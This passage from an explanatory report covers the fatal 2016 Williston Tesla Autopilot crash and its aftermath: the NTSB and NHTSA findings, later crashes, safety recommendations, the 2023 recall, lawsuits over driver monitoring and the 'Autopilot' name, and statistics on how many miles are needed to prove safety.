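NHTSA's summary at the opening of the case listed one crash, but its closing summary listed no crashes or deaths, presumably because the agency had decided that nothing had failed.

### The NTSB's probable cause

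The NTSB adopted its report on 12 September 2017. Investigators found no evidence that fatigue affected either driver, that phone use distracted the truck driver, or that alcohol or drugs impaired Brown. They also found no mechanical failure or fault in the highway's design. The truck driver had used marijuana before the crash, but the NTSB could not determine from his blood sample whether it had impaired him. Guards along the side of the trailer would probably not have saved Brown, because such guards are typically tested at 35 mph and the Tesla was traveling at 74 mph.

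The board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation", which kept him from reacting to the truck. It named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor because it allowed Brown to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

One of the board's 13 findings was that investigators could not determine the reason for Brown's inattention, which seems to conflict with the board's attribution of it to overreliance on automation. The two are consistent if overreliance explains why he felt able to stop watching the road, while what he did instead remains unknown. Even so, the board had to infer his state of mind from how he used Autopilot, chiefly from the 25 seconds in 37 minutes for which the car detected his hands on the wheel,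 and from his use of the system on unsuitable roads. It acknowledged that he might not have known Tesla's guidance or might not have followed it. The log alone could not show whether Brown trusted the car or had dozed off, although no other evidence suggested that he was tired.

### Roads and steering-wheel torque

The two agencies agreed that Tesla had not designed its automatic braking to respond to a truck crossing the car's path. The NTSB then asked why the car had let Brown use Autopilot on a road where trucks could cross. It found that if an automated system does not limit its own use to the conditions it was designed for, "the risk of driver misuse remains". Version 8 of Tesla's software had not solved this problem.

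The NTSB also rejected the car's use of steering-wheel torque, the turning force of the driver's hands, to check that the driver was paying attention. It called torque a "poor surrogate" for attention because driving is mainly a visual task. It drew on research going back to the early 1990s which found that people are bad at monitoring automation and at other tasks that require passive vigilance. Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo also sold Level 2 cars that relied on torque.

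Other ways to monitor drivers were already available or nearly so. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on the 2018 CT6, tracked the driver's head position with a small infrared camera on the steering column, and Toyota had put an eye-tracking system in its Lexus cars. A United Nations regulation due to take effect in early 2018 still checked for hands on the wheel but shortened the wait, with a first warning after 15 seconds and a controlled switch-off after one minute. Brown last touched the controls 111 seconds before the crash, so under the UN timing his car would have warned him within 15 seconds and, if he had still kept his hands off the wheel, ended automatic steering at least 50 seconds before impact. He might equally have touched the wheel and looked away again, as he probably had after earlier chimes. Tesla later told the NTSB that its cars in Europe met the UN timing, so the shorter intervals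 were evidently feasible.

### Data that only Tesla could read

Tesla gave the NTSB 53 kinds of measurement and 42 kinds of error message from the 42 hours before the crash. Because only Tesla could decode the car's log, the board concluded that nobody can analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

Federal rules had addressed a version of this problem in 2006. They do not require a car to have an event data recorder, a device that stores a car's movements just before and during a crash, but they specify what a recorder must capture and require carmakers to provide a way for others to read it. NHTSA estimated that about 92 per cent of light vehicles of model year 2010 had a recorder that met the standard, but the NTSB reported that the share had since fallen as carmakers developed their own data systems. The Model S had no such recorder. Even if it had, the 15 measurements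 in the rule would not have shown whether the driver or the automation was in control.

NHTSA also depended on Tesla for the crash logs, images and mileage in its case file. Neither agency accused Tesla of supplying false data, and the NTSB based its case against Autopilot's design on Tesla figures that were unfavourable to the company. But outsiders could not check those figures.

### The seven recommendations

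The NTSB issued seven new recommendations, all aimed at how makers limit, monitor and record automation.

| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | US Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand automated controls in a crash, including the vehicle's control status and how often and for how long the controls acted |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a method to verify that makers of Level 2 cars include safeguards limiting the systems to the conditions they were designed for |
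| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the department's data definition as a benchmark for new vehicles with automated controls, and make the data readily available to at least NTSB investigators and NHTSA |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Set a standard reporting format, and require makers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the systems on |
| H-17-41 | Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo | Build in safeguards that limit the systems to the conditions they were designed for |
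| H-17-42 | The same six carmakers | Develop ways to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and alert a driver who is not engaged |
| H-17-43 | Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Association of Global Automakers | Tell member companies why such safeguards are important |

In its seven recommendations, the board did not ask carmakers to make their cars recognise crossing vehicles. It instead repeated its 2013 request for radios that let vehicles warn one another. The board also did not call for a recall or for Tesla to rename Autopilot. Its two requests to carmakers specified results rather than a technology, so companies could choose between cameras and other sensors. That freedom made compliance harder to judge, because the board did not define how much more effective a new way of monitoring drivers had to be.

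### Automation "because we can"

Board member Christopher Hart agreed with the NTSB report and added a statement to it, which Chairman Robert Sumwalt joined. Hart argued that the aviation industry had once introduced automation simply because the technology existed, and had learned from experience to design for how people and machines perform together. He saw the Williston crash as an example of what can happen when companies automate "because we can", without giving enough thought to the human.

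Hart argued that few owners read the manual, and even fewer people who borrow a car do. Those who read it may forget it, and owners impressed by their car may test its limits. Hart also found the manual ambiguous about roads such as US-27A, and he criticised the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know that they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is flying, but the public may conclude from the name that the car needs no attention.

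Hart was also troubled that some cars stop in their lane if the driver does not respond to the warnings. The NTSB had investigated many highway crashes into slowed or stopped traffic, most of which happened despite conspicuous warning signs, and no signs warn other drivers of a car that stops without notice. Where a system has no "graceful exit", Hart suggested, it may be better to avoid the situation altogether. This complicates the case for stricter driver checks, since checks that end the same way would leave more cars stopped in fast lanes. Hart still expected automation to save tens of thousands of lives a year in the long run by removing driver error.

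### Whether both agencies can be right

The two reports appear to contradict each other on how Autopilot monitored drivers. NHTSA wrote that Tesla's work on misuse appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk to safety" that misuse might present. The NTSB found that the way Autopilot monitored and responded to the driver's hands "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement".

Some of the disagreement comes from the different standards the agencies applied. To force a recall, NHTSA must be able to prove in court that a defect exists and poses an unreasonable risk. In January 2017 it had one fatal crash of this kind and a set of other crashes in which it saw no pattern. The NTSB needed only to show that the design had contributed to a single death, which it could do without showing that the whole fleet was unreasonably dangerous. The agencies also considered partly different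 software, because NHTSA gave Tesla credit for version 8, while Brown's car ran version 7.1.

Despite these differences, the agencies' findings still conflict on whether the safeguards worked. The NTSB's objection to torque also applies to version 8, which still judged attention by the driver's hands. If the check cannot establish where a driver is looking, the long distraction that NHTSA called foreseeable could happen again. NHTSA's own bulletin had described a system that fails to allow for inattentive drivers as a possible unreasonable risk. The commonsense balance of cost and safety does not help Tesla much, because the car already classified the roads it was on and could have used that information to block Autopilot. NHTSA had reasonable grounds to close the case with the crash record it had, but its published evidence did not fully support its statement that Tesla had dealt with misuse.

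The agencies also drew different lessons from the finding that most crashes develop in less than three seconds. NHTSA used it to show that the lapse in Williston was unusually long. In its 2020 report on another fatal Autopilot crash, in Mountain View, California, the NTSB cited it as evidence that Tesla's alerts came too late. By then Tesla had shortened the intervals, but at 90 mph a car could still travel for ten seconds, or a quarter of a mile, before the first alert. The board also recommended in that report that NHTSA evaluate Autopilot for defects, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. NHTSA opened a second Autopilot investigation in August 2021, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Receives Special Order from NHTSA Regarding Autopilot Probe*.

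Consumer groups had objected from the start. Consumer Watchdog said in *In "Midnight Action" NHTSA Ends Probe of Fatal Tesla Florida Crash* (2017) that NHTSA had "wrongly accepted Tesla's line" and blamed the human, when the name Autopilot and Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the car too much. The complaint about marketing has some merit, since NHTSA had left the name out of its inquiry and Hart later raised the same point. Consumer Watchdog also suggested that officials of the outgoing administration were hurrying to please an industry they might soon work for, but it offered little evidence beyond the fact that NHTSA closed the investigation on the last full day of the Obama presidency.

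Two months before the case closed, Consumer Reports (2016) had told NHTSA that lives were at risk if automakers oversold automation or failed to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. It also wanted Tesla to disable hands-free operation, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Releases Final Findings on Fatal Tesla Collision* (2017), and cited research in which drivers took between 3 and 17 seconds to regain control after an alert. At 74 mph, a car travels about 325 to 1,850 feet in that time. Brown's task was harder because his car gave him no alert.

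According to the Eno Center for Transportation's summary, Musk answered such criticism by arguing that carmakers should release these features as they develop them, so that the features start saving lives as early as possible. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. It added that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over. This position is consistent with the SAE levels, which make the driver responsible for watching the road at Level 2. It also resembles GM's argument that its wheels were safe for owners who followed the instructions, which the court in 1975 did not accept as a complete answer.

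## The 2019 Delray Beach crash and the fate of the recommendations

At 6:17 am on 1 March 2019, less than three years after the Williston crash, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of a truck trailer that was crossing US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and coasted for another 1,680 feet. The driver, 50-year-old Jeremy Banner, died. The NTSB had issued its seven recommendations 17 months earlier. Tesla had not officially responded to them, and NHTSA had declined to act on the one most important for this kind of road.

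### Delray Beach and Williston compared

The truck was leaving a farm by a private driveway. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) found that the truck driver slowed at the stop sign but did not stop, and crossed at about 11 mph. He told investigators that he had seen two vehicles coming and thought one had flickered its lights to let him through. The Tesla's log showed no change in its headlights for at least 45 seconds before the crash, so the signal, if there was one, did not come from Banner's car.

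| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided, two lanes each way, with junctions and driveways | The same layout, with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles |
| Light | Clear afternoon | Clear, just before dawn twilight |
| Speed and limit | 74 mph in a 65 mph zone | 69 mph in a 55 mph zone |
| Autopilot on before impact | About six minutes without a break | 9.9 seconds |
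| Last sign of the driver's hands | 111 seconds before impact | 7.7 seconds before impact |
| Attention warning in that time | None | None |
| Collision warning or braking | None | None |
| Contributing causes named by the NTSB | Autopilot's design | Autopilot's design, Tesla's failure to limit its use, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify such limits |

Tesla blamed the 2016 crash on a white trailer against a bright sky, but the Delray Beach crash happened in darkness and the car still did not react, which weakens that explanation. Tesla told the NTSB that the camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the camera and radar had never agreed on an object. Automatic emergency braking on the Model 3 still needed that agreement, although Musk had talked in 2016 of using the radar separately from the camera. Tesla also said that it had not designed the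 warning and braking functions to handle crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. The 2018 car therefore still had the limit that NHTSA had identified across the industry in 2017.

By 2019 Autopilot gave its first hands-off warning after 60 seconds at 25 mph and after about 25 seconds at 69 mph. At the higher speed, a car covers more than 2,500 feet in that time. Banner's car had not detected his hands for 7.7 seconds, which Tesla said was too short to trigger a warning. The UN rule's 15-second limit would not have triggered one either. A stricter steering-wheel timer would have helped Banner only if it had been so strict that most drivers would have found it intolerable. A camera monitoring his eyes might have helped if he was looking away.

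Nobody knows whether Banner was paying attention. His phone records show no call or text, toxicology tests found no alcohol or common drugs, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. The board attributed his inattention to overreliance on automation, as it had with Brown, but on weaker evidence. Brown's log covered 37 minutes of Autopilot use, while Banner's showed less than ten seconds, on a road he drove every day. The sensor measures turning force, so it can miss a driver who holds the wheel lightly.

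He also had less time than Brown. A security camera filmed another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, when Banner was about 405 feet away, and the truck began to cross after that. Under the assumptions used above for Williston, an alert driver at 69 mph needs about 380 feet to stop, which leaves almost no room for delay. At the 55 mph limit he would have needed about 265 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. That conclusion is fair, since a driver could also have steered or begun to slow when the truck failed to stop at its sign, but the margin was narrow.

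Of the board's 2017 recommendations to carmakers, H-17-41 bears most directly on this crash. It asked them to restrict Autopilot and competing systems to the roads for which they were designed. Tesla's manual ruled out roads with cross traffic, and US 441 had 17 gaps in its median in the same five miles. If the software had enforced that restriction, Banner could not have switched on Autosteer there and would have had to steer, though cruise control might still have held the car at 69 mph.

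### What the Mountain View crash added

On 23 March 2018, between the two Florida crashes, a Tesla SUV on Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash attenuator, the cushion at the end of a concrete barrier. The driver died. According to CollisionWeek (2020), the NTSB found that he took no evasive action, which was consistent with distraction by a portable device, and made nine new recommendations.

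The NTSB addressed four of the recommendations to NHTSA, extending the requests it had made after the Williston crash. It asked the agency to add cross-traffic vehicles, roadside hardware and other common obstacles to its consumer tests of collision avoidance (H-20-1), and to examine whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk (H-20-2). It also asked NHTSA to develop a performance standard for driver monitoring with SAE International (H-20-3), and then to require systems that met the standard in every new Level 2 car (H-20-4).

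### NHTSA's replies

On 15 September 2017, three days after the board adopted the Williston report, NHTSA wrote to SAE International to ask for help defining what a car should record about its automation. But NHTSA (2018) told the board it had "no current plans" to develop a method for verifying that manufacturers limit where Level 2 systems work. It said it would use its recall powers if it found a defect trend or a system that did not perform as designed. That did not cover the Williston or Delray Beach crashes, because the systems had performed as designed in both.

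In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) asked the NTSB to close the recommendation and gave fuller reasons. A system's design conditions include weather, light, traffic and speed as well as road type. Level 2 systems vary widely, and makers can change them with an overnight update. Federal standards must be objective and practicable, and NHTSA thought a single standard covering all of this would be extraordinarily difficult, "if not impossible". It added that a car whose automation works only on mapped roads is hard to test on a track, because the automation will not switch on there.

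These difficulties are real for weather or traffic density but much smaller for road type, the condition at issue in both Florida crashes. If a car can look up the road it is on, its software can keep the system from engaging there, and a maker could provide a test mode for track engineers. NHTSA could have started with road type. Instead, it left the matter to the driver, reasoning that Level 2 systems rely on an attentive driver to manage the conditions, which is close to what Tesla had told the board.

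NHTSA was more willing to consider testing. It had published nine draft test procedures for comment in November 2019, some for cars that cross or turn across the vehicle's path, and said it might add such tests to its ratings once the research was complete. NHTSA responded to the request to examine Autopilot by saying it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted, but it opened one 14 months later.

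### Where the seven recommendations stand

Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB by then, wrote to Musk in October 2021. PBS reported from her letter that Tesla had not responded to the board's two recommendations in four years, and that it was now letting customers try its more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes. The other five carmakers had all described what they would do, according to IMPO's *NTSB Chair Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Tesla had sent investigators a diagram of its revised warning times, but it never told the board whether it accepted the recommendations.

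Of the seven recommendations made after Williston, only H-17-43 has a closing date on the NTSB's list. The table gives the ratings the board published in January 2020.

| Number | Request | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Define the crash data that automated controls should record | SAE wrote a data-logger standard, but for Levels 3 to 5 | Open |
| H-17-38 | Verify that Level 2 systems limit their own use | NHTSA declined in 2018 and 2020 | Open; response rated unacceptable |
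| H-17-39 | Apply the data definition to new cars and give investigators access | NHTSA researched the question but set no such requirement | Open |
| H-17-40 | Standard reports of incidents, crashes and miles | The 2021 order covers crashes but not miles | Open |
| H-17-41 | Carmakers: limit systems to suitable conditions | Five carmakers answered; Tesla did not | Open; acceptable for five, awaiting Tesla |
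| H-17-42 | Carmakers: sense the driver's engagement better | Five carmakers answered; Tesla did not | Open; acceptable for five, awaiting Tesla |
| H-17-43 | Trade associations: tell members why limits matter | – | Closed 15 September 2024 |

An acceptable rating means the board accepted a carmaker's plan, but not necessarily that every car the company sells now has the safeguard. The rating also depended on the letters reaching the right companies. In 2017 the board sent Volvo's letter to Volvo Group North America, a truck maker, but by 2020 it listed Volvo Car USA as the recipient.

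The data recommendations made the most progress for vehicles that the public cannot buy. The standard SAE adopted, J3197, covers automated driving systems, so it leaves out Autopilot and every other Level 2 system. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB pointed out that much federal effort had gone to Levels 3 to 5 while there were lessons to learn from cars already on the road. In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened the period that ordinary event data recorders must cover before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. Twenty seconds would cover all of Banner's last use of Autopilot, but less than a fifth of the time between Brown's last touch of the controls and his crash.

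### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA came closest to meeting H-17-40 in June 2021, when it issued Standing General Order 2021-01. The order requires makers of cars with Level 2 systems, and companies that run automated vehicles, to report crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For Level 2 cars, it originally covered crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, deployed an airbag, or required a vehicle to be towed. Companies had one day to file a first report.

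NHTSA has since amended the order three times. Under the version in force since June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash, and they need not report a Level 2 crash whose only listed consequence was a tow. This cuts paperwork on minor collisions, but it also means that crash counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable, because a fall in reported crashes after mid-2025 may come from the new threshold.

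The order lets companies ask NHTSA to withhold three items as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold all three. Outsiders can therefore count Tesla's crashes but usually cannot learn how one happened or whether the road suited the system, which is what the NTSB most wanted to know about Williston.

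Tesla's reports have also come late, and four years into the order NHTSA still depended on the company to learn when its cars had crashed. In October 2025 NHTSA (2025) told Tesla that it was auditing the company's compliance after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier.

### The second Autopilot investigation

NHTSA had thought an inquiry unnecessary in 2020, but it opened one on 13 August 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot had run into stopped emergency vehicles. In June 2022 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, a stage the 2016 inquiry never reached.

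NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out the results. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.
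- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer without meaning to.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.

In 59 of the crashes that investigators examined in detail, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least ten. Most of the drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired weak driver monitoring with a system that placed few limits on where and how people used it, and that this mismatch had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

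This reverses the main basis for the 2017 decision, that Tesla had dealt with foreseeable misuse. With several hundred crashes to compare, NHTSA now saw a pattern it had not seen in 2017, partly because the fleet had grown and investigators had far more data. The NTSB, however, had already criticised the design feature at fault on the basis of a single crash.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in a series of meetings that began on 16 October 2023 (NHTSA, 2024), and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. The recall covered every model equipped with any version of Autopilot, 2,031,220 cars in all. Tesla's filing, as quoted by NHTSA, described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings on driver monitoring, but the company agreed to add warnings and checks.

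The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off. According to Teslarati, it also added checks when a driver engaged Autosteer, used it off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and it suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were in charge. The update did not block Autosteer on roads with cross traffic, so Banner could still have used it on US 441, though he would have had to satisfy more checks.

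On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. Cars with the remedy had continued to crash, and the agency's first tests of them had raised concerns. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Tesla had reported 20 crashes since the update. That number is hard to interpret alone, because nobody expected the update to end all crashes and NHTSA did not publish the miles driven.

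By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that need a workshop visit come near that figure, but it measures only installation. NHTSA opened the query into whether the update keeps drivers attentive more than two years ago, and its outcome remains unclear. The agency has also upgraded a separate inquiry into how Tesla's driver-assistance software performs in poor visibility to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles.

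### The Banner suit and punitive damages

Banner's family sued Tesla over the same design choices the NTSB had criticised. The trial judge allowed them to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. He based his decision on Tesla's failure to act on the known risk from cross traffic, its failure to restrict Autopilot to limited-access highways, and its use of wheel torque instead of a camera to monitor the driver.

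Tesla appealed. It argued that Banner was a software engineer who knew cars well, that the manual and a user agreement had told him Autosteer was for highways without cross traffic, and that a message reminded him to pay attention each time he switched it on. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court agreed that punitive damages were not allowed. Judge Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, wrote that Florida law requires negligence equivalent to criminal manslaughter for such damages. He found that Tesla's features were "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards. Meeting regulatory standards means less than it seems to, because there was no federal standard for Level 2 systems.

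The court did not decide whether Autopilot was defective. Tesla settled the case on confidential terms in July 2025, days before the company went to trial in Miami over another death (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway*, 2025).

### Benavides v. Tesla

That death happened on 25 April 2019, eight weeks after Banner's. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

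The plaintiffs called Autopilot defective on three grounds. It worked on a road Tesla had not designed it for, it monitored the driver only through the steering wheel, and it did not brake for objects outside the car's lane. The first two correspond to recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

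Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and its arguments were these:

- McGee caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark, had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention.
- No car on sale in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted, and none could have avoided the crash at that speed.
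- Holding makers liable because a few reckless drivers misuse a safety feature will discourage them from offering such features.
- The jury should not have heard about Musk's predictions, Tesla's handling of the crash data or other accidents.
- The Banner ruling barred punitive damages, and Florida law in any case capped them at three times the compensation Tesla owed.

The strongest of these points is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. It is also far from certain that a camera alert would have stopped him from reaching for his phone. The plaintiffs answered that he reached for it because he believed the car would protect him. Tesla's claim about what was available in 2019 is carefully worded. Cadillac already sold a Level 2 system that monitored the driver's head and worked only on mapped highways, so two of the three features existed together, but the third, braking for a vehicle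 parked off the road, was not available.

The dispute over data resembles the NTSB's complaint that only Tesla could read its logs. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered the data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla stressed in its motion that the judge had found no bad faith, but that she sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

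Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. So did a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which objected to any legal duty to fit features that are not yet standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. If the court keeps the finding of liability but applies the cap, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can refile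 it.

### The name "Autopilot"

NHTSA's first inquiry did not address the name "Autopilot", but courts and a state regulator later did. In May 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, let a fraud claim over another fatal crash proceed because the name was "plausibly misleading", according to Electrek. He also ruled that the plaintiffs could sue over Musk's statement that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. Tesla settled the case before trial, so no jury decided whether the name had misled the driver.

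The California Department of Motor Vehicles had brought its own case in 2022 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years without objecting, and that its warnings told drivers what the systems could do. An administrative law judge found the marketing misleading and proposed to suspend Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla objected that no customer had come forward to complain. That is a weak defence for a safety matter, since drivers who overestimate their cars have no reason to complain until something goes wrong.

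Early in 2026 Tesla stopped using the Autopilot name in its US and Canadian marketing and removed Autosteer from the standard equipment of new cars in both countries. The department then dropped its threat of suspension. New cars there come with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, but buyers who want the car to steer itself must pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The ruling explains the name change better than the removal of Autosteer. The department had not demanded that removal, which gives Tesla more subscriptions to sell.

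The change could make drivers safer or less safe. Drivers now steer the standard car themselves, as the board would presumably have preferred on a road like US 441. The paid system is still Level 2, and Tesla offers it for city streets and junctions as well as highways, so its software must handle cross traffic and its driver must watch for it. Cars already sold with Autosteer kept it.

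## Measuring safety by miles driven

Tesla first defended Autopilot publicly by comparing miles driven per death. In its statement of 30 June 2016, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), the company said that Brown's death was the first in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, while one death occurs every 94 million miles on US roads. Readers could easily conclude that Autopilot was safer than a human driver. Makers of automated cars still argue this way, now citing far more miles.

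### One death in 130 million miles

One death in 130 million miles is a rate of 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.06 for the United States as a whole. Road deaths are rare and mostly independent of one another, so the Poisson distribution describes how their number varies by chance. It can be used to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates consistent with the observed count.

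One death in 130 million miles gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or from a fiftieth of the national rate to four times it. At a true rate of 4.3, Autopilot would have produced 5.6 deaths on average over that distance, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been 2.5 per cent. At a true rate of 0.02, the chance of seeing at least one death would have been about the same. If Autopilot had been exactly as dangerous as average driving, Tesla would have had a 60 per cent chance of recording no more than one death. If it had been twice as dangerous, the chance would have been 24 per cent. The same day, CleanTechnica quoted an observer who said that one event "is not enough data to allow a meaningful statement".

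One more death would have reversed the comparison. If Autopilot was also on in the Handan crash of January 2016, and Tesla's total included miles driven in China, there had been two deaths in 130 million miles, or one every 65 million.

The two figures also describe different kinds of driving, a problem that more miles would not have fixed. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, where human drivers also go further between deaths (Robohub, 2016). The national figure includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, and people in old cars with poor crash protection. Every car with Autopilot was less than two years old. Few Tesla owners were young drivers, the group that crashes most. Drivers were also supposed to supervise Autopilot throughout, so the 130 million miles reflect the combined performance of Autopilot and its drivers, including every time a driver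 stepped in. Most of these differences make Autopilot look safer, and they cannot be corrected for using Tesla's two numbers alone.

### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy research organisation, calculated how far fully self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Fortune (2016) reported the results on 12 April, 25 days before the crash.

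The simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. When that chance is only 5 per cent for a fleet no better than human drivers, a clean run gives 95 per cent confidence that the fleet's rate is below theirs. For a confidence level C:

(1 − F)^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F), which is very nearly −ln(1 − C) / F

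The approximation in the last step holds because F, the fatality rate per mile, is very small. At a confidence level C of 0.95, the numerator is about 3.0, and dividing it by 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

By this formula, even if Brown had survived, 130 million miles without a death would have given Tesla only 76 per cent confidence that Autopilot matched the national rate. One death raises the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

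It takes much more driving to show that a fleet is better than human drivers by a given margin. If the human rate is H and the fleet's true rate is L, the required distance is:

n = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L))²

The first constant sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk of wrongly declaring a fleet safer. The second gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed. A fleet that was 20 per cent safer would need to drive 11 billion miles to prove it, which would take the same hundred cars 518 years. A fleet that was 5 per cent safer would need to drive 215 billion miles.

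| What the fleet has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human one, if it has no such event at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is 20 per cent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

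Kalra and Paddock called even these results optimistic because they had treated the human fatality rate as known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and police never hear of many injuries and crashes. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need other evidence, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios.

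The calculation also assumes that the car does not change while it accumulates miles. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended the RAND result for a system and a pattern of use that stay the same, when accident-free driving is the only evidence. Tesla has never met the condition of an unchanged system, because it updates its software several times a year. Strictly speaking, miles driven on version 7.0 provide little evidence about the safety of version 8.

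A larger fleet can drive the required miles in fewer years. Kalra and Paddock considered a developer testing a hundred cars before release, while Tesla's customers drove 130 million miles in under nine months. A company that sells a system first can eventually collect enough miles to judge it, but its customers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

### The 40 per cent claim

When NHTSA closed its first inquiry in January 2017, it had more promising data than the single death in Tesla's figures. It had counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, which are much more common than fatal ones, and found that the rate for the same models fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. Musk quoted the finding on Twitter the same day.

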